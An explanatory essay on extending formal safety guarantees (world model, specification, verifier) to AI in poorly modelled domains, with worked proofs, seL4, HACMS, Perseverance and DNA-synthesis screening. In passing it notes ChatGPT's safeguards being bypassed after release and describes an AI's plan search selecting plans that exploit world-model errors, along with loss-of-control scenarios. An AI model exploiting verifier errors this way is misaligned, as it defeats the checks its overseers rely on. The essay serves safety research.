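# Extending formal safety guarantees for AI to domains that are poorly understood

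## What a formal safety guarantee says, and where it already works

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof, based on a stated model of the world, that a system stays within a stated specification or that its probability of violating the specification is no higher than a given limit. Engineers have such guarantees for some operating-system kernels, compilers and machine controllers. Some AI researchers want them for AI systems too, including systems that would act in medicine, in the economy or among people generally. Nobody has comparably good models of those settings, and it is often unclear how to write the specification.

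The usual alternative to a formal guarantee is testing. Testers try a system on many inputs and its developers fix the failures they find, but this doesn't show what would have happened on the inputs nobody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A long clean record has a similar weakness. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble and human drivers then start to drive more aggressively around such cars, the record no longer describes the conditions the car faces. This kind of change, between the conditions in which people gathered the data and those in which they use the system, is called distribution shift. Dalrymple and colleagues want theory to make AI safer, as it did for bridges. About a quarter of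 the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and they credit a deeper theory of structures with bringing the rate below 0.4% per decade.

### World model, specification, verifier

The proposal called guaranteed safe AI has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that uses the world model to check whether the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification. It produces a quantitative result that outsiders can audit.

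Ordinary software verification often doesn't need a world model. For example, one can prove that a sorting program always returns a sorted list by considering only its inputs and outputs. But whether a drug-design program ever proposes a molecule that poisons a patient depends on what the molecule does in the body, so proving the program safe requires a mathematical model of how molecules affect patients.

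A formal safety guarantee holds *relative to a model*. The theorem has the form "if the world behaves as model M describes, then the system satisfies specification S". Proving it doesn't show that the world behaves as M describes. People have to support that assumption with measurement and experience, as they would any other claim about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues soften this a little by requiring the world model to include every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err by allowing too many behaviours. A simplified model that allows every behaviour the detailed system can show, and perhaps more, is a *sound abstraction* of it. If nothing bad can happen in the simplified model, nothing bad can happen in the detailed system. The extra behaviours reduce the system's performance, since it must guard against things that cannot occur, but do not make it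 less safe.

### A vehicle, a wall and an inequality

Suppose a vehicle is on a straight track that ends at a wall, with a line painted one metre before the wall. Let *d* be the vehicle's distance to the line in metres and *v* its speed in metres per second. The vehicle can hold its speed or brake, and braking reduces its speed by *b* = 8 metres per second every second. The world model contains nothing else. The specification is that *d* never falls below zero.

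Once a second, the controller reads *d* and *v* and checks whether the vehicle could still stop in time after one more second at its present speed. The stopping distance is *v*²/2*b*, so the test is whether *v*²/2*b* ≤ *d* − *v*. If so, the controller holds the speed for the next second; otherwise, it brakes the vehicle to a stop and keeps it there.

Simulation cannot settle whether this always works, because there are infinitely many combinations of distance and speed. A proof by *invariant* can. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that no step of the system can make false. The specification itself will not serve as one: a vehicle half a metre from the line at 20 metres per second satisfies *d* ≥ 0, and a moment later it does not. A stronger condition does the job:

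*v*² ≤ 2*bd*

In words, there is always enough room left to stop. The proof has four steps.

- The condition holds at the start. This is an assumption: nobody releases the vehicle at full speed next to the wall.
- The condition implies the specification. A square is never negative, so 2*bd* is never negative, so *d* is never negative.
- Holding speed preserves it. During the second *v* stays the same and *d* shrinks by at most *v*, and the controller has just checked that *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*d* − *v*).
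- Braking preserves it. After *s* seconds of braking the speed is *v* − *bs* and the distance is *d* − *vs* + *bs*²/2. Square the speed, multiply the distance by 2*b*, and both sides of the inequality turn out to have changed by the same amount, −2*bvs* + *b*²*s*². The side that was smaller is still smaller.

The guarantee covers every permitted starting point and all future time. For example, a vehicle that starts 100 metres from the line at 20 metres per second holds its speed until it is 40 metres away, then brakes and stops 15 metres short.

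The inequality is a *certificate*, a mathematical object that implies the property and is much easier to check than to find. Checking this one took a few lines of algebra, while finding it takes some insight or a search. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government research programme, gives the Lyapunov functions of control theory as the standard example. It also describes neural networks trained to serve as certificates where nobody could write one by hand.

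If rain weakens the brakes so that they take only 4 metres per second off the speed each second, the vehicle needs 50 metres to stop. It still starts to brake at 40 metres, so it crosses the line at almost 9 metres per second (about 32 kilometres an hour) and hits the wall. The proof is still correct, and a proof checker would still accept it, because it is a theorem about *b* = 8. The claim that this vehicle will not hit the wall also depended on the belief that its brakes match that value, which is false in the rain.

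### Two kinds of uncertainty

One repair is to replace the exact value of *b* with a lower bound. If the engineers are sure only that *b* is at least 4, they can put 4 into the controller's test and require the proof to hold for every braking strength from 4 upwards. It does, because stronger brakes stop the vehicle in less distance. The controller is now more cautious, so a vehicle that starts 100 metres from the line begins braking 60 metres from it, and on a dry day stops 35 metres short. The theorem still doesn't cover ice, where *b* is perhaps 1.

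The engineers have used *nondeterminism* here, which means their model contains a set of possible behaviours with no probabilities attached, and the verifier must check every one. (When the alternatives are whole world models, the set is called a *model set*.) This suits *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, where nobody can justify assigning a single probability. For example, if the operator has just laid a new surface and no one has tried braking on it in the rain, any probability of poor grip would be invented.

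*Bayesian uncertainty*, the more familiar kind, expresses what people know as a probability distribution over the possibilities. Suppose good records show that it rains on one day in a hundred. Then the original controller, which was built for dry brakes, provably crosses the line on at most 1% of days. The two kinds can also be combined. If the records show only that it rains on between one and five days in a hundred, the bound that holds for every distribution in that range is 5%. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both kinds of uncertainty and count this among the key challenges.

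### How strong a guarantee can be

They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with similar scales for world models and specifications.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Produces no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that auditors can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills test templates with random content to widen coverage |
| 4 | Invents new test inputs in response to the system's outputs (black-box fuzzing) |
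| 5 | Does the same while also looking at the system's internal states (white-box fuzzing) |
| 6 | Samples in such a way that it would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines that eventual coverage with white-box fuzzing, starting where trouble seems likeliest |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much of the system's state space a finite run has covered |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
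| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

In their view, a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above. The guarantees at levels 6 and 7 are *asymptotic*, meaning that the estimate approaches the truth as computing time grows without limit. Someone who stops the run after a week has no figure for how far off the estimate still is, and level 8 supplies that figure. At level 9 the bound is *sound*, meaning that the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is no higher than the stated number. A formal proof in the ordinary sense is the case where that number is zero. Level 10 matters less than it might seem, because once a computer has checked a formal proof, people need to trust only the checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long.

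The scale grades the verifier alone. The proof about the vehicle belongs at level 10, and it belongs there in the rain as well.

Few guarantees amount to "no harm, ever, anywhere". A *partial guarantee* is weaker than that in a stated way, and there are four ways.

- It can cover fewer outcomes. The vehicle's theorem concerns the line, and leaves out what hard braking does to the passengers.
- It can cover a shorter time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. They also give a simple reason why time matters. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that is 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand.
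- It can cover a smaller region. Developers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and traffic for which they designed the car, and a guarantee need hold only there.
- It can hold with a probability below one, like the 1% bound for the vehicle on a track with known weather.

Weakening a guarantee far enough in any of these ways makes it *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but too weak to inform a decision. The extreme case is a guarantee that the chance of harm is at most 100%.

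### Software

Software has a nearly ready-made world model. Programming language definitions and processor manuals specify what each instruction does to memory. People wrote those rules, and manufacturers build chips to follow them. The state is a finite pattern of bits that a machine can read exactly, and engineers can express many of their requirements in the same terms, such as that one program must never write to another's memory.

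The best-known result is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that must run with full privileges and that keeps other programs apart. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 consists of about 10,000 lines of C and that its proof of correctness takes up about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years. The proof took eleven, and the team spent nine more on proof tools. The central theorem is that the C code behaves only as the kernel's formal specification prescribes. Further theorems establish that, in suitable configurations, no program can read or alter another's data without authorisation. On some processors, the proof extends down to the machine code.

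seL4's proofs assume, among other things, that about 340 lines of assembly code, some 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware are all correct, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The developers list these assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. None of the theorems applies once a cosmic ray has flipped a bit. The theorem about secrets also assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information could leak. The developers know that it does not, because a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

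The seL4 project has recorded no functional defects in verified code since completing the kernel's correctness proof in 2009, over more than fifteen years of testing and use. In the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel: the assumptions about hardware, the assumptions about the compiler, and the start-up code. CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, has a similar history. Fisher and colleagues recount that a team with a tool for stress-testing compilers found 325 bugs in various C compilers. The few in CompCert were in an unverified part and in the hardware model. Where there is a proof, the remaining errors seem to be concentrated in its assumptions, which is also where the vehicle's error was.

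HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, put seL4 and related tools into vehicles. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers knew the whole design and source code but could only attack remotely. At the start, professional hackers spent six weeks on each vehicle and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved that it never misuses memory, discards every malformed or unauthenticated message, and eventually passes every valid message it receives to the motor controller. The hackers had another six weeks and did not break in. In a later round, the researchers gave them full control of one compartment, which ran an ordinary unverified Linux system, and seL4 kept them inside it.

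*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how the programme eventually tested its work on a helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird. During a flight in Arizona in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft flew on safely. The flight is strong evidence for a narrow claim. Most of the helicopter's software had no proof, and the argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole system was still informal. The quadcopter's three theorems concern memory and messages, not whether it stays in the air.

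### Perseverance

The gap between code and world is wider still in the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in February 2021, which people sometimes cite as a success for formal verification. During the descent, a system called Terrain Relative Navigation compared camera images with a stored map so that the craft could avoid boulders and cliffs. In *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars*, Hupcey and Campbell, who write for Siemens, report that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the company's PropCheck tool on this system. The tool checked the design of an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task. PropCheck explores every state that such a circuit can reach from legal inputs and looks for violations of properties that the engineers have written down. Related tools checked that signals passing between parts of the chip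 with different clocks could not leave it in an unpredictable state. Hupcey and Campbell conclude that the verified design is free of bugs for all legal inputs, but it is more exact to say that it is free of violations of the properties the engineers wrote down.

That proof covers the logic of a chip but not the rest of the onboard software. Slides from JPL (2021) show that the same vision computer also had a general-purpose processor with its own flight software. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) surveyed two decades of autonomous software on NASA spacecraft and found that most of the effort to check it went into testing and human review. With a few exceptions, the only formal methods used were automatic code scanners.

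There was no proof that the landing itself would be safe. *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* (Villar, Giovingo and colleagues, 2018) notes that engineers cannot fully test a Mars landing under flight conditions, and lists end-to-end simulation among their methods. The mission's guidance lead, Swati Mohan, said in IEEE Spectrum's *No Sleep Till Jezero* (2021) that models and simulations put the chance of a safe landing above 99%. That figure was an estimate, not a bound, because nobody had proved that the simulations included everything the real atmosphere, parachute and ground might do. Before the landing, the mission's deputy project manager, Jennifer Trosper, said in JPL's *NASA's Next Mars Rover Is Ready for the Most Precise Landing Yet*, "No Mars landing is guaranteed." About half of all earlier attempts had succeeded. After the landing, Way, Dutta and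 colleagues compared the predictions with the flight data to learn where the models needed work, in *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* (2022).

### What makes a domain well modelled

These cases suggest three tests for whether a domain is well modelled. Its dynamics must be known well enough for someone to write down how the state changes, with limits on the error. Its state must be measurable closely enough to tell whether the conditions of the proof hold. People must also be able to specify, in the model's own terms, what is acceptable.

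The vehicle on the track can fail any one of them. In the rain, the assumed dynamics no longer held. On a dry track, a sensor that reads 20 metres too long would also make the vehicle stop too late, because the controller would start to brake 20 metres from the line when it needs 25. If a child runs onto the track ahead of the line, the theorem remains true but doesn't protect the child, because the specification doesn't cover that case.

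Formal specifications can be hard to write even for software. Fisher and colleagues say that a correct compiler can be defined in one sentence (the output must mean what the input meant), but nobody can define a correct microkernel concisely. They think this is part of why the seL4 microkernel took so much more work than the CompCert compiler. Chien describes a related problem with spacecraft. To verify a planning program, engineers need formal statements of how the planner works and of the conditions to check, which take enormous effort to write and may contain mistakes.

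Other machines pass two of the tests but fail the third. For an aircraft landing, the equations of flight are well established, and the requirement that it touch down on the runway is easy to state. But when a neural network steers the approach from camera images, a proof also needs a model of which image the camera will produce from each position. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry identify the lack of a mathematical model of this relation as a central challenge. The image also depends on conditions such as haze, worn paint and a low sun.

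## Why the dynamics of biology, economies and people resist modelling

Engineers modelling an aircraft that lands by camera lack one part of the world model, which is how the camera image depends on the aircraft's position. For a patient, a market or a crowd, they lack most of the model, for several unrelated reasons. It helps to consider these reasons separately because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a faster computer doesn't help when the equations are unknown.

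### Six obstacles

Biologists often don't have the equations they would need to build a model. JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with fewer than 500 genes, is a good test case. The J. Craig Venter Institute made it from a simple natural bacterium by removing more than half of the genome. In a close relative, JCVI-syn3.0, genes with no assigned function still make up 17% of the genome, according to *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells*. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes a kinetic model of syn3A, built by Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues, that tracks the amounts of substances and the rates of reactions. They found 30 essential genes whose function nobody knew. Researchers have since assigned functions to all 452 of its protein-coding genes, partly by comparing them with genes in other species and predicting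 the shapes of the proteins. But biologists can know that a protein is probably a pump without knowing how fast it pumps. Economists have many equations but disagree about which ones to use.

Predicting how a system will behave also requires knowing its initial state, not just its equations. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity also depends on what human cells contain, which people have to find out by observation.

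In some systems, small errors in the starting point grow until the forecast is useless. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one millionth exceeds 1 after 20 steps, and measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten steps. Some properties of these systems can still be proved. Nobody can predict for long where a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) will be, but one can prove that it never swings higher than its energy permits. This limit is an invariant, like the inequality that kept the vehicle behind its line. Nobody has found an invariant of a brain or an economy that would be as useful for guaranteeing safety.

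The computation may also be too large to carry out. Writing down the exact state of *n* quantum particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, the list has more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Chemists know the equations that govern a protein but can solve them only approximately.

Unlike molecules, people respond to predictions about themselves, which makes them harder to model. Suppose a navigation app forecasts whether a side road will be clear. A thousand drivers will take the road and jam it if the app forecasts that it will be clear, but they will stay away and leave it clear if the app forecasts a jam, so either forecast is false. More data on past traffic would not help. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point in 1976 about models for economic policy. The patterns that economists measure under one policy depend on what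 people expect, and people revise their expectations when the policy changes. An AI system that set prices or advised millions of people would face the same problem as the app.

Adversaries look for the model's errors. If a model is wrong about one input in a million, ordinary users will rarely meet that input, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties (Dalrymple et al.). In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which cannot happen in the digital model of the chip.

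### What critics predicted, and what has changed

In 2024, critics of guaranteed safe AI drew three predictions from obstacles like these, all about the near term:

- Nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best there will be guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour, over short periods.
- Nobody will obtain strong proofs against threats that are difficult to model, which include most or all of the gravest ones.
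- For most threats, nobody will have the detailed data on initial conditions that a strong proof needs.

(They also doubted that AI would supply the missing models in time.)

Everyone accepts part of the prediction about the physical world, since a guarantee is always relative to a model, but people disagree about "rough" and "short". Civil engineers know the limits of their models, and the bridges they build stand for decades. Researchers have also proved parts of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, safe in a model where the aircraft respond correctly to its advice. But bridge engineers can choose shapes and materials whose behaviour they can calculate, and nobody can redesign a patient in the same way.

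The critics cited a 2022 simulation from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as evidence about modelling. The simulation used Luthey-Schulten's kinetic model to cover 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell. The cell has about two billion atoms, but the model did not simulate them individually.

In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, the same group (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) extended the simulation from 20 minutes to the cell's whole cycle, including growth, DNA replication and division, in three dimensions. The cycle lasts 105 minutes and takes six days to compute on two graphics processors, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. On average, the simulated cycle's length was within two minutes of the real one's.

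The result is an estimate, not a bound. The simulation averages over the movements of individual molecules, and an average is little guide to how far a single cell might deviate from it. The researchers also refined the simulation against experiments, so some of the agreement may be a fit and not a prediction. More detailed models are less complete. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes one in which each particle represents several atoms. To keep the computation manageable, the model cell has about half the diameter of the real one, and so about an eighth of its volume. The model includes only those small molecules for which parameters were available.

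A human body is still far too large to simulate this way. It has around 36 trillion cells. Even if each were as simple as syn3A and had no effect on its neighbours, simulating the body at the speed of the 2026 simulation would require 72 trillion graphics processors, and one year of its life would take 82 years to compute.

On initial conditions, the critics pointed to a map of human brain tissue that scientists at Google completed in 2024. It covered about a millionth of a brain, filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) and still needed people to correct it by hand. At that rate, a map of a whole human brain would fill more than a million petabytes. Researchers have mapped a fruit fly's whole brain, but it has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The scientists also had to cut the tissue into slices to scan it, so their method cannot supply initial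 conditions for a living patient, and a wiring map doesn't record which neurons are firing.

The prediction about hard-to-model threats looks strongest where the harm depends on what people come to believe. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, a modeller would need to know whose minds to model, but the reader might post the answer, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. It is also unclear what counts as misleading, since a genuine photograph can deceive people who see it out of context.

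### Harmless DNA, or no listed pathogens

How good the world model must be depends heavily on what is being guaranteed. Both sides repeatedly use DNA synthesis as an example. A synthesis machine builds strands of DNA to order, and a customer could try to order the genome of a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss two guarantees against this, one much more difficult than the other.

The ambitious proposal covers any genetic sequence. For each order, an AI system would use a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, criticizes this kind of proposal in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a sequence is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress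 in microbiology", as well as quantum chemistry. The proof would have to rule out both that the sequence is the genome of a new virus and that it could do harm once someone inserts it into a human cell.

A bound doesn't strictly require a perfect simulation of the body, because the verifier could reject every sequence it cannot classify, though this would block much useful research. But it would still have to prove that the sequences it accepts are harmless, and that proof would have to cover how bodies respond to them.

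The narrower guarantee is that a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues count this among the tasks that need no complex specification or world model. An order is a DNA sequence written in a four-letter alphabet. A program compares it with the list and refuses it if it matches an entry exactly or nearly. The proof has to show that no matching order reaches the hardware that builds the strand. This is a theorem about text and control flow, much like the theorem that the HACMS quadcopter discards every malformed message. Supporters also describe a stricter version, in which the machine would accept only orders digitally signed by a body that has approved the sequence, and sensors would erase the machine's cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it.

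The narrower proof leaves out a good deal:

- It doesn't cover a pathogen that nobody has listed, or a variant too different from the listed ones to match.
- It doesn't cover pieces that match nothing separately and that someone joins afterwards.
- It applies to one design of machine, while other machines without the check may remain in use.
- It assumes that the machine in the laboratory is the machine in the proof, with no manufacturing defect and no hidden bypass. Only physical inspection can support that.

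Requiring signatures leaves the committee that signs to judge whether a sequence is harmful. The narrow guarantee would still be worth having. The genome of smallpox is public, and a machine that provably refuses to make it closes the most direct route to producing the virus. Critics are right that nobody can prove an arbitrary sequence harmless, but checking a list doesn't require such a proof.

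### Can physics supply the missing models?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the position paper, have argued for a much deeper foundation, in which proofs of a system's safety are based on the laws of physics.

The argument starts from the claim that people already know the relevant physical laws. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics is unfinished, but they see good reason to believe its best theories are completely accurate in certain domains. The open problem of quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to present AI systems. They cite the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together underlie everything in everyday life. His claim covers energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas breaking a chemical bond takes fewer than ten. The specification would also require the system to stay within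 the domain where the theories hold. Supporters add that engineering already works in layers. Chip designers reason about logic gates, which rest on physical layouts, which rest on the electrodynamics of the materials.

Most critics dispute the steps between the layers, not the laws themselves. Their example is water freezing under high pressure, where it forms several different kinds of ice. An educated person given only quantum field theory would have no idea how this happens. People learned about these ices from experiments, which then guided the search for approximations that work. Engineers who study friction, optical fibres or semiconductors each use their own approximations, chosen with the help of measurements made at the level they study.

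Defenders reply that an unlimited computer running the exact equations would get the freezing point right. They also point to *ab initio* methods, which start from fundamental physics, have no adjustable parameters and already predict many properties of materials. Yet density functional theory, the standard *ab initio* method for decades, consistently underestimated the band gap, which largely determines how well a material conducts. Its users knew this from measurements and, to their credit, didn't tune the error away.

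For a formal guarantee, the dispute depends on what a sound abstraction requires. Suppose that a detailed state *x* can turn into *x′*, and that a simplified state *a* represents *x*. The simplified model must then allow *a* to turn into some *a′* that represents *x′*, and someone has to prove this for every step the detailed system can take. An approximation that agrees with experiment to three decimal places does not qualify until someone has proved a limit on its error. To meet this standard for the vehicle's brakes, engineers would have to derive "at least 4 metres per second every second" from the molecules of the tyre and the road. Instead, they brake on the road and measure. Omohundro may well be right about the laws, but the guarantee would still depend on that measurement.

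Relying on engineering practice is riskier when there are adversaries. Design rules for bridges work partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could probably build in a fault while obeying every written rule, and a proof that the design follows the rules would not catch it.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it. Two of the levels use *probabilistic causal models*, which describe what influences what, and how strongly, so researchers can use them to estimate the effects of an intervention.

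| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's construction |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from, for example, the scientific literature |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have audited in full |
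| 4 | Models of real phenomena that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 0 has no world model because nobody has written down the assumptions, while level 5 has none because the proof doesn't need any. The sorting program, which returns a sorted list whatever happens outside the computer, is close to level 5. One system can mix levels, for example with strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it.

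The paper assigns models that engineers write by hand to level 4 or 5. Its examples are controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, and it mentions epidemic simulators in the same passage. That rating seems too high for the simulators, since nobody has derived the spread of influenza from physics. Level 3, where the guarantee depends on whether the auditors were right, fits them better and is probably the highest level within reach for biology or economics.

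Even level 3 may be unattainable for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They would keep the model interpretable by having it allow a set of behaviours for each person.

### Three replies to the sceptics

They also anticipate the objection that the world is too complex for an adequate model, even in principle, and answer it in three ways.

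A world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, so that an unreliable model gives a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. The difficulty is deciding how much uncertainty to include. A model of a drug that allows every outcome from cure to death is never wrong, but any guarantee based on it is vacuous. A narrower range can be mistaken. If a modeller puts the highest safe dose between 10 and 20 milligrams and it is really 5, the model is false even though it includes uncertainty.

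In many scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the system carries out complicated plans very reliably. It could hardly do so without accurate models of the world. So if AI can become that dangerous, accurate enough models must be possible.

This argument works fairly well against the claim that chaos rules out good models in principle, but it doesn't show that people will have such models when they need them. The models might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that nobody can read. The attacker has an easier task than the verifier, because the attacker needs only one plan to work and can try another if the first fails, while the verifier has to be right about every plan it approves. An AI system could also cause a disaster without a good model, through effects that neither it nor anyone else foresaw.

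The last answer to the objection is that it applies to every approach. Any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be part of the portfolio of safety work but thinks that verifying an AI against a world model doesn't remove the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen.

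Proving a conclusion from assumptions is worthwhile if the assumptions are easier to check than the conclusion itself. The proof of seL4 replaced a question about 10,000 lines of C with a list of assumptions that people can check one by one, and the defects found since then have been among the items on that list. A proof about an arbitrary DNA sequence brings no such gain, because "this model of the human body is accurate" is at least as hard to establish as "this sequence is harmless". The fact that everyone makes assumptions therefore doesn't show that a world model is worth building in a given domain.

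We can also have good evidence of safety without much of a model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They assumed that future patients would resemble past ones. That assumption is far weaker than a theory of the body, but it fails under distribution shift, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues don't want to depend on it for powerful AI.

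### How model error compounds

They claim that a guarantee can reflect the model's unreliability, and give as an example the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from the discussion of partial guarantees. Here ε is an upper bound on the chance that the model is wrong at any one step of an *n*-step plan. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it is right there, it is right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)². By the same reasoning, it is right at all *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

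For small ε this is close to e^(−εn), so the remaining assurance depends on the product of ε and *n*. In the earlier example, ε = 0.001 over 1,000 steps gives a product of 1 and leaves 37% assurance. With ε = 0.000001 over the same number of steps, 99.9% remains. The table shows the remaining assurance for a system that takes one step per second.

| Chance of error per step | 1,000 steps (17 minutes) | One day | One year |
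|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 92% | almost 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 97% |

These are lower limits. The system may do better, because not every error in the model leads to harm.

The calculation holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been no error so far*. Limiting each step's overall chance of error isn't enough. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,000 steps will go wrong, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each step has an error probability of only 0.001, but an error is certain, so the assurance is 0%, not 37%. Without knowing how errors depend on one another, one can conclude only that the chance of any error is at most *n* times ε. With ε at one in a million, this bound still gives 99.9% assurance over 1,000 steps, almost the same as the original calculation.

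Measuring ε is much harder. If a model makes no errors in *N* independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts ε below 3/*N* with 95% confidence. Supporting a figure of one in a million therefore takes about three million error-free trials. A machine that takes a step every second would complete these in about 35 days. If each trial is a course of treatment, they require about three million patients, followed for long enough to detect harm that appears late.

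The trials must also resemble the conditions of use, and in these domains they often won't. People change their behaviour once the system is in operation, and adversaries target the inputs where the model fails. The AI system's own search for good plans can also make the trials unrepresentative. Suppose it considers ten million plans, and the model wrongly passes one in a million of them as safe, so that about ten dangerous plans pass. If those plans score highest because they skip a precaution that the others take, the system will choose one of them. The error rate for the plan it chooses is then close to 1, even though the rate for a plan picked at random is one in a million.

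## Proving safety for a whole set of possible models

To stop plans from exploiting an error in the world model, we can require each plan to pass in many models that don't share the error. The guarantee changes from "the system meets specification S in model M" to "the system meets S in every model in the set". The engineers who replaced a braking strength of 8 with "at least 4" were already doing this. The set must contain the right model, but nobody needs to know which one it is.

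A single plan has to work for every model. A doctor who can test which of two infections a patient has can pick a different drug for each, but without the test, the doctor needs one drug that is safe for both.

### People as sets of behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues would model each person as a set of possible behaviours, so the modeller only has to say what people will not do, without predicting what they will do.

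Suppose that bystanders in the earlier example wait behind a line six metres from the track. In the model, each of them can stand, walk, run or turn back at any moment, but never move faster than 3 metres per second, so nobody can reach the track less than two seconds after crossing the line. The vehicle brakes as soon as anyone crosses. Dry brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so from any speed up to 16 metres per second (58 kilometres an hour) it has always stopped by the time someone reaches the track. The proof covers infinitely many paths, and its only assumption about people is their top speed.

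### Interval probabilities and the worst-case equation

Many problems involve chance as well as ignorance. The standard model for them is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. In medicine, the states might be a patient's conditions and the actions might be treatments. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys a version for cases where people know only that the probabilities lie in some set. In the simplest form, an interval Markov decision process, each probability has a lower and an upper limit.

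Let *V*ₙ(*s*) be the highest probability of avoiding harm for *n* more steps that a controller can guarantee from state *s*. It is always 0 in a harmful state, and *V*₀ is 1 in every other state. For the other states, the later values follow from

*V*ₙ₊₁(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [ min over *P* in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of Σ *P*(*s*′) *V*ₙ(*s*′) ]

Here 𝒫(*s*, *a*) is the set of distributions that the model allows for the next state *s*′. The minimum selects the most harmful distribution in the set for each action, and the maximum then selects the action whose worst case is least bad. This equation is the worst-case form of the Bellman equation used to solve ordinary Markov decision processes.

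The minimum is easy to find when each probability is given as an interval. Suppose that a treatment improves a patient's condition with a probability of 60–90%, leaves it unchanged with 5–30% and causes harm with 1–5%. The algorithm first gives each outcome its lower limit, which accounts for 66% of the probability. It then assigns the remaining 34% to the worst outcomes first, so harm gets 4 more percentage points, no change gets 25 and improvement gets the last 5. The worst case is therefore 65% improvement, 30% no change and 5% harm.

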